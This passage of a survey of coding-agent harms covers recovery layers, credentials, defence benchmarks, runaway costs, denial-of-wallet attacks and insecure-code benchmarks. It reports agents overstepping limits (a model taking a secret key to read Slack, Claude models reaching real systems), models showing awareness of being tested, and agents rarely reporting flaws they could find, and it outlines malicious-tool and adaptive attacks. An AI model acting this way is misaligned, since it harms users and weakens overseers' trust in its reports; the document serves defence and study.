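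The same condition applies to backups. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends putting the means of recovery outside the "failure domain", the part of a system that one failure can destroy. Railway restored PocketOS's data from a separate copy that met this condition. A company should also keep backups from several dates, since the newest may already contain the damage, as happened when one agent wrote an invisible character into a document. It should test restoring them before an emergency. Yan describes a case in which resuming a task displayed an older history as if it were current.

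Backups are usually too infrequent to save the last hour's work. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files, to protect that recent work. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate area and leaves the original alone. The agent then works as if the change had been made to the real files. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

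YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. Undo doesn't help once the agent has read a secret, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens certain locations, including the home folder. The user's answer can apply to a file or folder from then on, no matter which command touches it. This avoids the weakness of filters that match command text.

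The researchers tried Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS on the 11 tasks with hidden side effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks and stopped to ask in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks without being told to look for it. In the remaining 3, it accepted the side effect as part of the job, for example by treating the deletion of a source folder as normal for a deployment. The original files survived in all 11 tasks with YoloFS, but in those 3 the user would have had to notice the problem in the final review to keep them. Reviewing one list of changed files is easier to do well than answering dozens of prompts, though a tired user could also approve it without reading it carefully.

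On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS cut its average interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex without YoloFS succeeded in every task, also with an average of 0.4 interruptions, so the improvement depends on which product someone already uses.

The tests of hidden damage used projects of only 10 to 41 lines, and a long list of changes in a large project might be harder to judge. YoloFS also runs only on Linux and covers only files, so it cannot hold back a change to a remote database or an email that the agent sends.

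### Live credentials

For remote systems, least privilege is the more reliable protection, so that the agent has no working credentials for any live system. Wang and colleagues found that the two most common causes of real-world harm were acting on the wrong target (23 of 72 incidents) and having authority to take a serious action that nothing checked (21). Both do less damage when the agent's credentials work only on a test system.

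This separation has to cover everything the agent can read. The PocketOS case showed that keeping live keys out of the task's own files is not enough if the agent can reach them elsewhere. It is safer to give the agent its own account and leave deployment to a separate system that holds the live credentials and acts only after someone approves the change.

Better models still need these safeguards. In simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but OpenAI recorded more cases of Astra searching for credentials. In one case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

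### Training models to avoid destructive actions

Developers can also train a model to request fewer harmful actions. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the session. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

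OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, GPT-5.4 scored 0.86 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.90, according to bayesiansapien (2026), a secondary digest of the results. The digest also reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.52 at undoing only its own changes while leaving the user's in place, up from 0.18 for an earlier model. The score for preserving the user's work rose only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.57. So as of April 2026, a leading model still had trouble telling its own edits from the user's.

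OpenAI's results from September look much better, but they come from different tests. In simulated office applications with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. With added instructions about when to ask for approval, the rate was 0.0% for both models. These added instructions also cut the rate of unintended outcomes of all kinds from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

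OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 73 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This awareness could make a model behave better than usual, but the gap between the models remained after OpenAI excluded those tasks. Astra's rate of about one task in 1,600 is low for a single developer, but a company running thousands of tasks a day would see several serious flags a day, and the monitor may miss other cases.

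### Four kinds of defence on the same incidents

Wang and colleagues added defences to 62 of their ROGUE-AI replications, taking each defence from the incident report or the vendor's later fix. For 25 of these, they also wrote an adaptive variant, a version of the incident changed with knowledge of the defence. The table totals their results across all five models.

| Kind of defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm, adaptive variant |
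|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tool calls | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

Instructions and labels work only if the model follows them, so their success varied by model. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 21 of the 26 harmful sessions and all 6 under the adaptive variants.

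The checks on tool calls include lists of allowed and forbidden actions, credentials with limited access, and spending caps. With these checks, the rate of harm was 4% on the original incidents but rose to 28% on the adaptive variants. The checks failed where they matched the form of an action and the variant changed only that form. Command filters have the same weakness. Limited credentials do not depend on how the agent words a request, so the increase is weak evidence of how well they work.

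Data-flow tracking records where each piece of data came from and uses that record to decide what the agent may do with the data. It held up best under the adaptive variants, and the agent still finished most tasks. The defences protected against different sets of incidents, though, so the rows are not a strict ranking.

Confirmation has a perfect score, but the simulated user never got tired and approved only actions requested in the task. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, let through 86% of dangerous commands. Confirmation also reduced task completion the most. With GPT-5.6-luna, the agent completed the task in 7 of 27 sessions (26%) with confirmation, against 94 of 234 (40%) with no defence, although 27 sessions are too few to measure the reduction precisely. The result supports asking for confirmation before a few serious actions, such as deleting a database, but not before every command,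 since real people would soon stop reading the prompts.

### Checking that the boundary is there

A guardrail can leave users unprotected if it is off or covers less than they think. Yan describes a user who wrote rules to stop Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, from deleting Git branches. The program listed 14 rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch. A contributor to the project reproduced the fault and found that the program loaded the rules but did not enforce them for shell commands. Yan found broken controls like this in 3 of 30 episodes. In another 17, the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered.

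The companies that build the models have made the same kind of mistake. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached another company's systems during testing, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that the review found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. By September, the count had risen to four.

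All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Their task was to attack computer systems, so these incidents don't show how often an ordinary coding agent would do the same. The configuration error could happen anywhere, because the instructions only described the intended sandbox, and no setting blocked internet access.

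Anthropic later searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. That search could only find harm that had already happened. A team could check for internet access before the first run by trying, from inside the sandbox, to reach an outside address it controls, and refuse to start if the connection succeeds. Jarmak recommends a similar test for approval gates, to prove that rejecting an action prevents it. The owner of the Gemini CLI rules could have found the fault by asking the agent to delete a branch that nobody needed. Such tests need repeating when the harness or its settings change, because an update can break a boundary that used to hold.

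## Runaway processes, loops and bills

An agent can do harm by using far more computing resources or money than its task justifies, even if it damages no files. Its code can exhaust the machine, for example by filling the disk. The agent's own loop can keep calling the model, and the provider charges for every call. An agent with cloud credentials can also launch machines that keep costing money after the session ends. A sandbox does not automatically prevent any of this. For example, a program that can write to only one folder can still fill the whole disk.

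### Code that exhausts the machine

An early example is The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in 2024. The system used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code for them, and draft a paper, for about $15 per paper. In one run, the model's edit to its experiment script made the script restart itself endlessly. In another, the experiments hit their time limit, and the model tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. The system also wasted disk space on checkpoints, which are copies of a model's state saved during training.

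Some commentators saw this as an AI system seeking resources and escaping its constraints. Others looked at the released code and disagreed, because there was no sandbox to escape from and apparently no rule against changing the time limit. The prompt said "we will run" a certain command after each change, without explaining that a separate program would do this, so the model may have thought it had to start the command itself. The released logs did not include these episodes, so the critics couldn't tell whether the time limit was in the harness or in the experiment script, which the model was supposed to edit.

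The objection is a good answer to claims about the system's motives, but a model trying only to finish an experiment can still write code that never stops. A time limit also gives no protection if the agent can edit the file that contains it. Sakana AI recommended sandboxing for both problems.

Few of the failures that Al Hasan and Biswas collected involved exhausted computing resources, but vulnerabilities that could cause this seem to be common. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study called AgentDoS that tested 20 open-source agents by fuzzing, which means running them on many generated inputs. The study found 36 vulnerabilities that could exhaust resources, in 16 of the agents. So the fault can be in the agent software as well as in the code that the model writes.

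The remedies are much older than coding agents. An operating system can cap the number of processes a program starts and the memory, disk space and processor time it uses. A disk quota stops runaway checkpoints before they fill the disk. A cap on processes stops a script whose copies pile up, but not one whose copies run one at a time. Stopping the second kind takes a time limit on the whole job, which a separate program has to enforce using settings the agent cannot change.

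These caps protect the machine but don't limit the bill for using the model. When the operating system stops a program, the agent reads the error message and can start the program again.

### Why long sessions cost more than proportionally

The model needs the whole context each time it chooses a step, so the provider charges for the same text again and again. Suppose a session starts with P tokens of context, each tool call adds a result of T tokens, and the agent calls the model N times. The first call reads P tokens, the second reads P + T and the third reads P + 2T. Call number N reads P + (N − 1)T. Adding these up gives the total input:

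N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

Zhang and colleagues give the same formula, which leaves out the text the model writes. The second term grows with the square of N, so costs rise quickly in long sessions.

If a session starts with 10,000 tokens of context and makes 100 calls, with a 5,000-token tool result added between calls, the model reads 25.75 million input tokens in total. The starting context accounts for 1 million of these and the accumulated results for 24.75 million. The last call alone reads 505,000 tokens, which is all the distinct text in the session, so the model reads each token about 51 times on average. Doubling the number of calls to 200 would raise the total to 101.5 million, almost four times as much.

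At an illustrative price of $2 per million input tokens, the 100 calls would cost $51.50. Providers reduce this by caching, or storing, the work already done on the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charging less to reuse it. OpenAI discounts cached input by 90%, according to *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026). If every repeated token qualified, the session would cost about $6.06. The cost would still grow faster than the number of calls, and doubling the calls would raise it to about $22.11. An edit near the start of the context can also prevent reuse of the cached text after it.

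Compaction replaces the history with a summary, so the model reads fewer tokens. If the harness cut the history back to almost nothing after every 25 calls, the example would need only about 7 million tokens. But the summary may omit something the agent needs, as happened when OpenClaw deleted a user's emails.

Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off with two providers by rerunning tasks with the full history, a compressed history or no history. Keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%. The increase is moderate partly because their measure accounts for the price of cached input and includes output. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with a compressed history completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, while agents with no history completed only 2 with each. The compression followed fixed rules, so these results do not show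 how well a summary written by a model would work.

### Loops that nobody stopped

An agent in a loop can use many tokens even when it is only waiting. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* (2026) describes a goal mode in Codex that restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn. The mode also required live checks to prove that the agent was still waiting for something, and each check reread a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens. In the company's archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode consumed half of all input tokens. People probably choose this mode for their largest tasks, so some of those tokens went to useful work.

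Sub-agents multiply the cost. A sub-agent is another copy of the agent that works on part of the task with its own context, so it has its own growing history to reread. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, a developer's post by rulestack, describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived sub-agents used 2.34 billion of those tokens. Each used about 106 million on average, four times the total in the worked example.

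Another loop occurred, with no attacker involved, in an agent that a financial-services company used to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, takes the case from Help Net Security's coverage of a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. The loop began when the agent came across a corrupted empty value and its formatting tool failed on the record. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

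Churchill retells the case second-hand and names neither the company nor the service that charged for the calls. The figures work out to more than four calls a second at about $3.30 each. That would be expensive for a short request to a language model, so the contexts may have been very long or the calls may have gone to another paid service. Either way, the agent kept retrying when the tool failed, which often works when a network connection drops briefly but could not repair a corrupted record.

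### An agent with a cloud account

DN42 is a network where hobbyists practise running the technology behind the internet's main connections. On 9 May 2026, an AI agent asked DN42's administrators for help joining. The agent said that its user wanted an index of the network, and that its key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, would expire the following week. The network engineer Lan Tian published the exchange in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

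The user had given the agent full access to AWS. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that the agent chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. It then applied its set-up template repeatedly, creating duplicates of the whole system. The user noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, so the "bankrupted" in Lan Tian's title is an exaggeration. DN42 members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

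Some of the waste may not have been the agent's fault, since Lan Tian's post has sections on wasting the agent's outgoing traffic and on trying "tarpits", traps meant to keep a language model busy. But the choice of machines and the duplicates were the agent's own mistakes. The duplicates show why retrying is riskier in a cloud account than on a laptop, because running a launch command twice can leave two sets of machines to pay for.

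The user reportedly concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might well have picked a smaller server, but it could still have run up the same bill because the credential had no limits.

### Denial of wallet

An attacker can also run up a victim's usage bill on purpose, which is called a denial-of-wallet attack. The term comes from earlier work on cloud computing, where a flood of requests can be expensive for a customer who pays for each one. Agents give attackers a new way to do this, because a tool can keep an agent busy or return text that the agent will reread for the rest of the session.

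Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, discuss such attacks under "unbounded consumption", a category defined by OWASP, a software security non-profit. In a simulator, they replaced harmless tools with malicious versions that made six language models produce far more text. Zhang and colleagues built the DoW-Bench benchmark and ran 243 sessions with models from six families. In their main scenario, an attacker controls what an already approved online tool returns. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tested a malicious skill, an installable package of instructions and scripts, in a full installation of OpenClaw. They used three commercial models and paid the actual bills.

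Each study reports how many times the attack multiplied consumption, but they measure different things.

| Study | What it counted | What it compared that with | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All input tokens in a session | Input to the first call of the same session | 14,293 times |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens per query | The same queries with harmless tools | 658 times |
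| Dong and colleagues | Median input tokens in a session | Median for normal requests | 16.4 times |

Every session with many calls scores high on the measure that produced 14,293, the figure that looks by far the worst. The worked example, which had no attacker, used 25.75 million tokens after a first call of 10,000, or 2,575 times as much. The costs in dollars are more informative. At listed prices, the most expensive attack session that Zhang and colleagues priced cost $3.40, which is 136 times the maximum of $0.025 for a harmless one. That is still a small sum unless the attack hits thousands of sessions.

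The figure of 658 is high largely because Mistral Large normally answered with only 87 tokens, compared with 57,255 under attack. Llama 3.3 produced more under attack, 81,830 tokens, but its multiple was only 315 because it normally used 260. Dong and colleagues found lower multiples partly because a real OpenClaw session already includes a long system prompt and descriptions of every installed skill. Some of their models also wrote short scripts that avoided part of the extra work.

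AgentDoS counts vulnerabilities, so its results cannot be placed on this scale. To compare the attacks fairly, someone would have to run them on the same tasks, models and agent software, and report the extra cost in dollars over a normal run.

The attacks are hard to notice for a user who checks only the final answer, because the agent can still get it right. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.3 completed the user's task in 96.2% of cases while under attack, compared with 98.1% when using the harmless tools. These results don't show that such attacks are common. Zhang and colleagues did not estimate how often they happen or explain why anyone would carry them out, and an attacker gains nothing directly from a victim's higher bill.

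### Budgets that halt the work

A cap on model calls would have stopped the ledger agent whatever caused its loop. Churchill recommends checking the limit before each paid action, then halting the agent and alerting a person if the action would exceed it. An agent should also stop when it cannot resolve an error. The harness can enforce this, for instance by allowing only a few failed attempts at the same step.

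A harness that compares spending with the budget only after each call can overshoot by the whole call, which is up to 505,000 tokens in the worked example. Several sub-agents working at once can overshoot by several calls. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that avoids this by reserving tokens in advance. The gateway calculates the most tokens the next call could use, which is its full input plus the maximum permitted output, and sends the call only if the remaining budget covers that amount. It then records the tokens the call actually used.

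Retries come out of a separate recovery budget that cannot be refilled during the task, so an agent can't get a fresh budget by failing. The gateway also limits the number of tool calls, the time each one takes and the size of its result. Chen and colleagues report that their design kept token use within bounds under attack and still let ordinary tasks succeed. However, someone has to divide each task into fixed subtasks before work begins and define how to check that each is complete. That is practical for processing orders but difficult for a programming task whose steps become clear only during the work.

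Codex has a simpler version, a token budget shared by the main agent and its sub-agents. The agent receives reminders as the budget runs down, and the harness aborts the turn when it runs out. Vaughan's example budget of 100,000 tokens would run out on the fifth call of the session in the worked example. Cached input counts in full, even though it costs a tenth as much, so the budget limits tokens rather than dollars. In June, Vaughan described the feature as part of version 0.142, but *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026), published in August, presents it as new in test versions of 0.147. Users can test the feature before relying on it by setting a very low budget and confirming that the agent stops.

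A budget that halts work limits the bill, but Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can still use up the budget and leave the task unfinished. For most users, that is much better than an unlimited bill. An agent that stops halfway through changing a database could do damage, though, so the harness should reserve enough of the budget to undo or complete the current step.

Zhang and colleagues also apply limits just before a tool's result enters the context. They cap the size of the prompt, its growth, the number of further calls and total spending. These limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed. In a live test, the limits blocked all 10 attack sessions and let all 20 harmless tasks finish. The harmless tasks had only four steps each, so the test gives little idea of how often such limits would interrupt a coding session of 100 calls. The recorded attacks also could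 not adapt to the defence, whereas a real attacker might spread the prompt's growth over more calls.

Few tool servers have such limits built in. Zhang and colleagues took a random sample of 95 from 3,830 public code repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents use tools published by other parties. Only 17 of the 95, or 18%, contained an enforced safeguard against excessive use. One of those limited cost, and none combined all four types of limit. Given the sample size, the share across all 3,830 could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 27%. People who use the other 78 may still have a limit in the harness or in the provider's account settings. The harness is the better place for a spending cap because a tool server has data only on the requests it receives, not on the whole session's bill.

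### Why alerts act too late

Many companies rely on email alerts when spending passes a threshold, but the billing data behind them can be out of date for cloud services. InfoQ reports that AWS's data lags by up to 24 hours. AWS Budgets, which can act automatically when spending passes a limit, uses the same data, so it acts after the money has been spent.

The delay also matters when attackers spend the money. A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude models. The agency had planned to use only a small, cheap model, but its keys gave access to every model on the service.

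AWS records the launch of a machine within minutes, long before the cost appears in the billing data, so an alert based on launches arrives much sooner than one based on billing. Someone still has to be awake to read it. If the DN42 bill built up evenly over 24 hours, it grew by about $270 an hour, and a user who responded within ten minutes would have lost about $45. The ledger agent spent more than $800 a minute, so a user who responded just as quickly would have lost more than $8,000. When an agent spends that fast, only a limit that blocks its next action is quick enough.

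InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own cloud account, with short-lived credentials and rules that block expensive machines. It quotes Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, who argues that an agent able to launch only small machines "caps its own damage". That holds only if the account also limits how many machines the agent can launch. The DN42 agent, for example, kept creating duplicates.

All of these alerts can miss spending that builds up slowly. The $375-a-month database that a developer's agent chose caused no sudden jump in cost, and a token budget would not have covered it. Cloud resources keep running after the agent stops, so the account should give everything an agent creates an expiry date and delete it on that date unless a person chooses to keep it. Storage that holds the only copy of someone's data should be exempt.

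## Security flaws in code written without an attacker

The code an agent leaves in a product can also do harm long after the session ends, through a flaw that nobody planted.

### A query that passes its tests

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that lists a customer's orders at the online shop. The agent writes this in Python:

```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
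    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function returns both orders for a customer who has two and an empty list for an unknown address, so it passes the tests that most developers would write.

The trouble is that the function joins the customer's text to the programmer's text, and the database receives a single string. Only the quotation marks separate the address from the command. If a customer named O'Brien has an apostrophe in their email address, the apostrophe ends the quoted value early and the database treats the rest of the address as part of the command. O'Brien only gets an error message, but someone who chose the text after the apostrophe with care could get every customer's orders. This is SQL injection. The corrected version is no longer than the first:

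```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE email = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (email,)).fetchall()
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database receives the command and the address separately, so nothing in the address can change the command. Both versions give the same results in the original tests. A test with O'Brien's address would reveal the flaw in the first version, but a developer who thought of that test would probably have asked for a placeholder already.

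### Counting code that is both correct and secure

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard list of kinds of software flaw, and each kind is called a CWE class. SQL injection is CWE-89. CWE-22 is path traversal, in which a request reaches files outside the folder it should be limited to. CWE-863 covers programs that let users do things they aren't authorized to do. A CVE record, by contrast, describes one vulnerability in a particular product.

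To measure how often a model writes such flaws, researchers give it many tasks, each with functional tests and security tests. Let F be the share of attempts that pass the functional tests, and S the share that pass both kinds. S/F is then the share of working code that also passes the security tests. S matters most because, as *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out, a function that does nothing is perfectly secure.

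In the best-known early study, Pearce and colleagues at New York University tested GitHub's Copilot in 2021, when it only suggested code. About 40% of the programs it produced were vulnerable, according to The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026). The study did not measure F.

*BaxBench* (2025) tests whether model-written code works and whether it is secure. The model has to write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The 392 tasks pair each of 28 backends with each of 14 programming frameworks. The test software starts each finished application, sends it ordinary requests and then tries exploits, which are scripted attacks on particular flaws.

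Results from October 2026 show why S/F can mislead when reported alone. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested each kind of prompt three times on the 28 backends, for 84 attempts per kind. Without security advice, 73 applications worked and 51 of those resisted every exploit. With a security prompt written to match the tests, 58 worked and 49 of those resisted every exploit. S/F rose from 70% to 84%, but S fell slightly, from 61% to 58%, because the prompt mostly replaced vulnerable applications with broken ones. When the model instead received relevant requirements from a security knowledge base, 67 applications worked and 58 of those resisted every exploit. S was therefore 69%, though the gain of seven applications over no advice could be chance.

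A successful exploit proves that the code has a flaw, but code that resists every exploit tried may still have flaws, because nobody can test every possible input. S is therefore an upper limit on the share of secure code, and sometimes well above the true share. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 write new exploits for the 28 BaxBench backends. These found flaws in more than twice as many solutions as the original exploits, which human experts had written. The researchers checked all 71 new security tests by hand and found only one that gave false alarms. But the new tests missed 164 flawed solutions that the experts' tests had caught, mostly because they did not look for passwords stored in plain text.

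The same team used this method to build AutoBaxBench, which has 40 new backends at three levels of difficulty. The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working code in 83% of attempts, about as often as on BaxBench (81%). Its S was 36%, compared with 60% on BaxBench. Stricter exploits probably explain much of that fall, since S was also 36% on the easiest tasks, which are simpler than those in BaxBench. On the hardest tasks, F stayed at 83% while S dropped to 25%. The larger applications gave the model more places to make a security mistake.

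### Flaws in changes to existing projects

Most programming work changes software that already exists. In each of the 318 tasks in *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025), the model must fill in a missing part of a function from one of 27 real C and C++ projects. Mistakes in these languages can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of its memory. The security test for each task is an input that crashed the project until its developers fixed the flaw.

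GPT-5 alone, with a few related functions in its prompt, scored 54.1% for F and 39.3% for S. When it could explore the whole project as an agent in the OpenHands harness, F rose to 79.6% and S to 51.3%. But S/F fell from 73% to 64%, meaning that a larger share of its working solutions had the flaw. Part of the drop may be because the extra tasks it solved were harder to get right. Shen and colleagues likewise found that agents improved mostly in correctness.

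Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 larger tasks covering 79 CWE classes. They based each task on a change that fixed a vulnerability in a Python project. They took the version before the fix, removed the whole feature and had a model write a request for it that did not mention the flaw. Agents then had to implement the feature again, which averaged 175 lines in the original code. Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent harness had the highest F, at 57.0%, but its S was 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable.

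One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular framework for building websites. If an account has no usable password, the secure version still runs a dummy check so the answer takes the usual time. The agent's version returned immediately, so although its answers were always right, an outsider could time them to work out which usernames existed.

Giving the agent security hints raised S only slightly and lowered F. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent exactly which CWE class to avoid, S rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, or about six more tasks, and F fell to 55.4%. When the agent had to list likely weaknesses before starting, S was 14.5% and F fell to 50.0%.

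### Scores for current models

Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents, runs newer models on an extended version of SusVibes. Its prompt asks the agent to follow security best practices. The table combines scores from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* for February to April 2026 with scores published in September in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

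| Agent and model | Scores from | Correct (F) | Correct and secure (S) | Flawed share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | February | 45.3% | 6.1% | 87% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | April | 76.5% | 16.8% | 78% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | September | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | March | 63.1% | 21.8% | 65% |
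| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |

Between Sonnet 4 and Fable 5.1, security improved faster than correctness in relative terms, as S grew sixfold from a very low start while F nearly doubled. But F gained more in percentage points (42, against 31 for S), so the share of all attempts that worked but had a flaw rose from 39% to 50%. A developer who accepts whatever passes the functional tests is now more likely to receive vulnerable code, because the agent fails outright less often. In the spring, Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* concluded that agents were not getting better at writing safe code, but the September scores have made that conclusion out of date.

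Changes in scoring are too small to explain the improvement. After Endor Labs revised its rules, the score for its March run of GPT-5.4 rose from 17.3% to 21.8%, much less than the gains in the table. Cheating is a more serious problem, because the fixes are public and an agent may find one in the project's history or reproduce it from its training data. Endor Labs removes confirmed cases (38 for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra), but any it missed would make S too high.

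The harness also matters. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5, Take Two* reports that an earlier model, Fable 5, scored 29% for S in Cursor and 19% in Claude Code. The framework the code relies on matters too. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had both agents build the same web application across 12 sessions, then ran 33 exploit tests. The differences in their scores came mostly from the framework. For example, a framework that uses placeholders in SQL queries by default protects against SQL injection no matter who writes the rest of the code.

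The security firm Veracode reports much slower progress. Across more than 100 models, the average pass rate in its security tests was 56% in 2026, up from 55% a year earlier (Trent, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*). This average hides progress by the few best models. GPT-5.5 led the summer results with 68%, while six of the eleven models in that round scored between 50% and 53%. By late October, Claude and GPT-6 models were at the top (Fadilpašić, 2026, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*). A company that picks a cheaper model may get little of the improvement in the table.

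### Flaws copied from nearby code

An agent working on an existing project tends to follow the code around its task, which keeps the project consistent but can also spread flaws. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues measured this effect in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026) by giving agents identical tasks and changing only the security of the existing code.

The first experiment had 96 tasks, 24 AutoBaxBench backends each in four frameworks. Each agent wrote the new backend either in an empty project, in a project with up to five secure applications, or in one with insecure versions of the same applications. These neighbouring applications were unrelated to the new one, and the prompt did not mention them. With insecure neighbours, S was on average 3.4 percentage points lower than in the empty project. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5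 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. With secure neighbours, S was 4.4 points higher on average.

The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. In each task, the agent had to fill in missing code where developers had once fixed a memory flaw. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version of the pair and insecure in the other. In OpenSC, which handles smart cards, a neighbouring file contained a similar loop, with or without a check that the program stays within its allotted memory. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file in both versions and included the check only when the file had it.

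Across five models, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower with the insecure code. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%, and the smallest drop was 25 points.

The 3.4-point and 35.4-point figures use different baselines. The first compares insecure neighbours with none, and the second compares insecure code with secure code. Comparing insecure neighbours with secure ones in the backend experiment gives a gap of 7.8 points. This is still much smaller than 35.4, probably because the agents could write a backend without reading its neighbours, whereas the C and C++ tasks required them to study the surrounding project. Each agent made 288 attempts per condition in the backend experiment, so a drop of two to four points for a single agent could be chance. However, the results for all three agents moved in the same direction, and the gaps in the C and C++ experiment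 are far too large to attribute to chance.

Those gaps probably overstate the effect in an average project. Sun and colleagues chose places where the project contained similar code, then made that code consistently secure or consistently insecure, whereas real projects often contain a mixture. They also counted a solution as working if the project compiled, which is a weaker check than functional tests.

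The type of flaw mattered too. Neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the new application had only small and inconsistent effects, so the agents were copying particular patterns rather than simply writing worse code when flawed code was nearby.

Prompts changed how much the agents copied from existing code. An instruction to follow the project's existing style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% next to secure code but only 68% next to insecure code. In the backend tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code. The agents seem to have relied less on all the existing code, rather than avoiding only its flaws. In a small test, instruction files maliciously written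 to discourage safety checks had no consistent effect (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, 2026).

The agents often knew enough to find the flaws in their own code but rarely mentioned them unless asked. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable solutions by three of the models and asked the agent, in the same conversation, whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. On average, it identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. Without that question, the agent's final message warned the user of the problem for 11.8% of vulnerable solutions by Claude Opus 5.5, 5.9% of those by Claude Opus 5, and none by the other three models.

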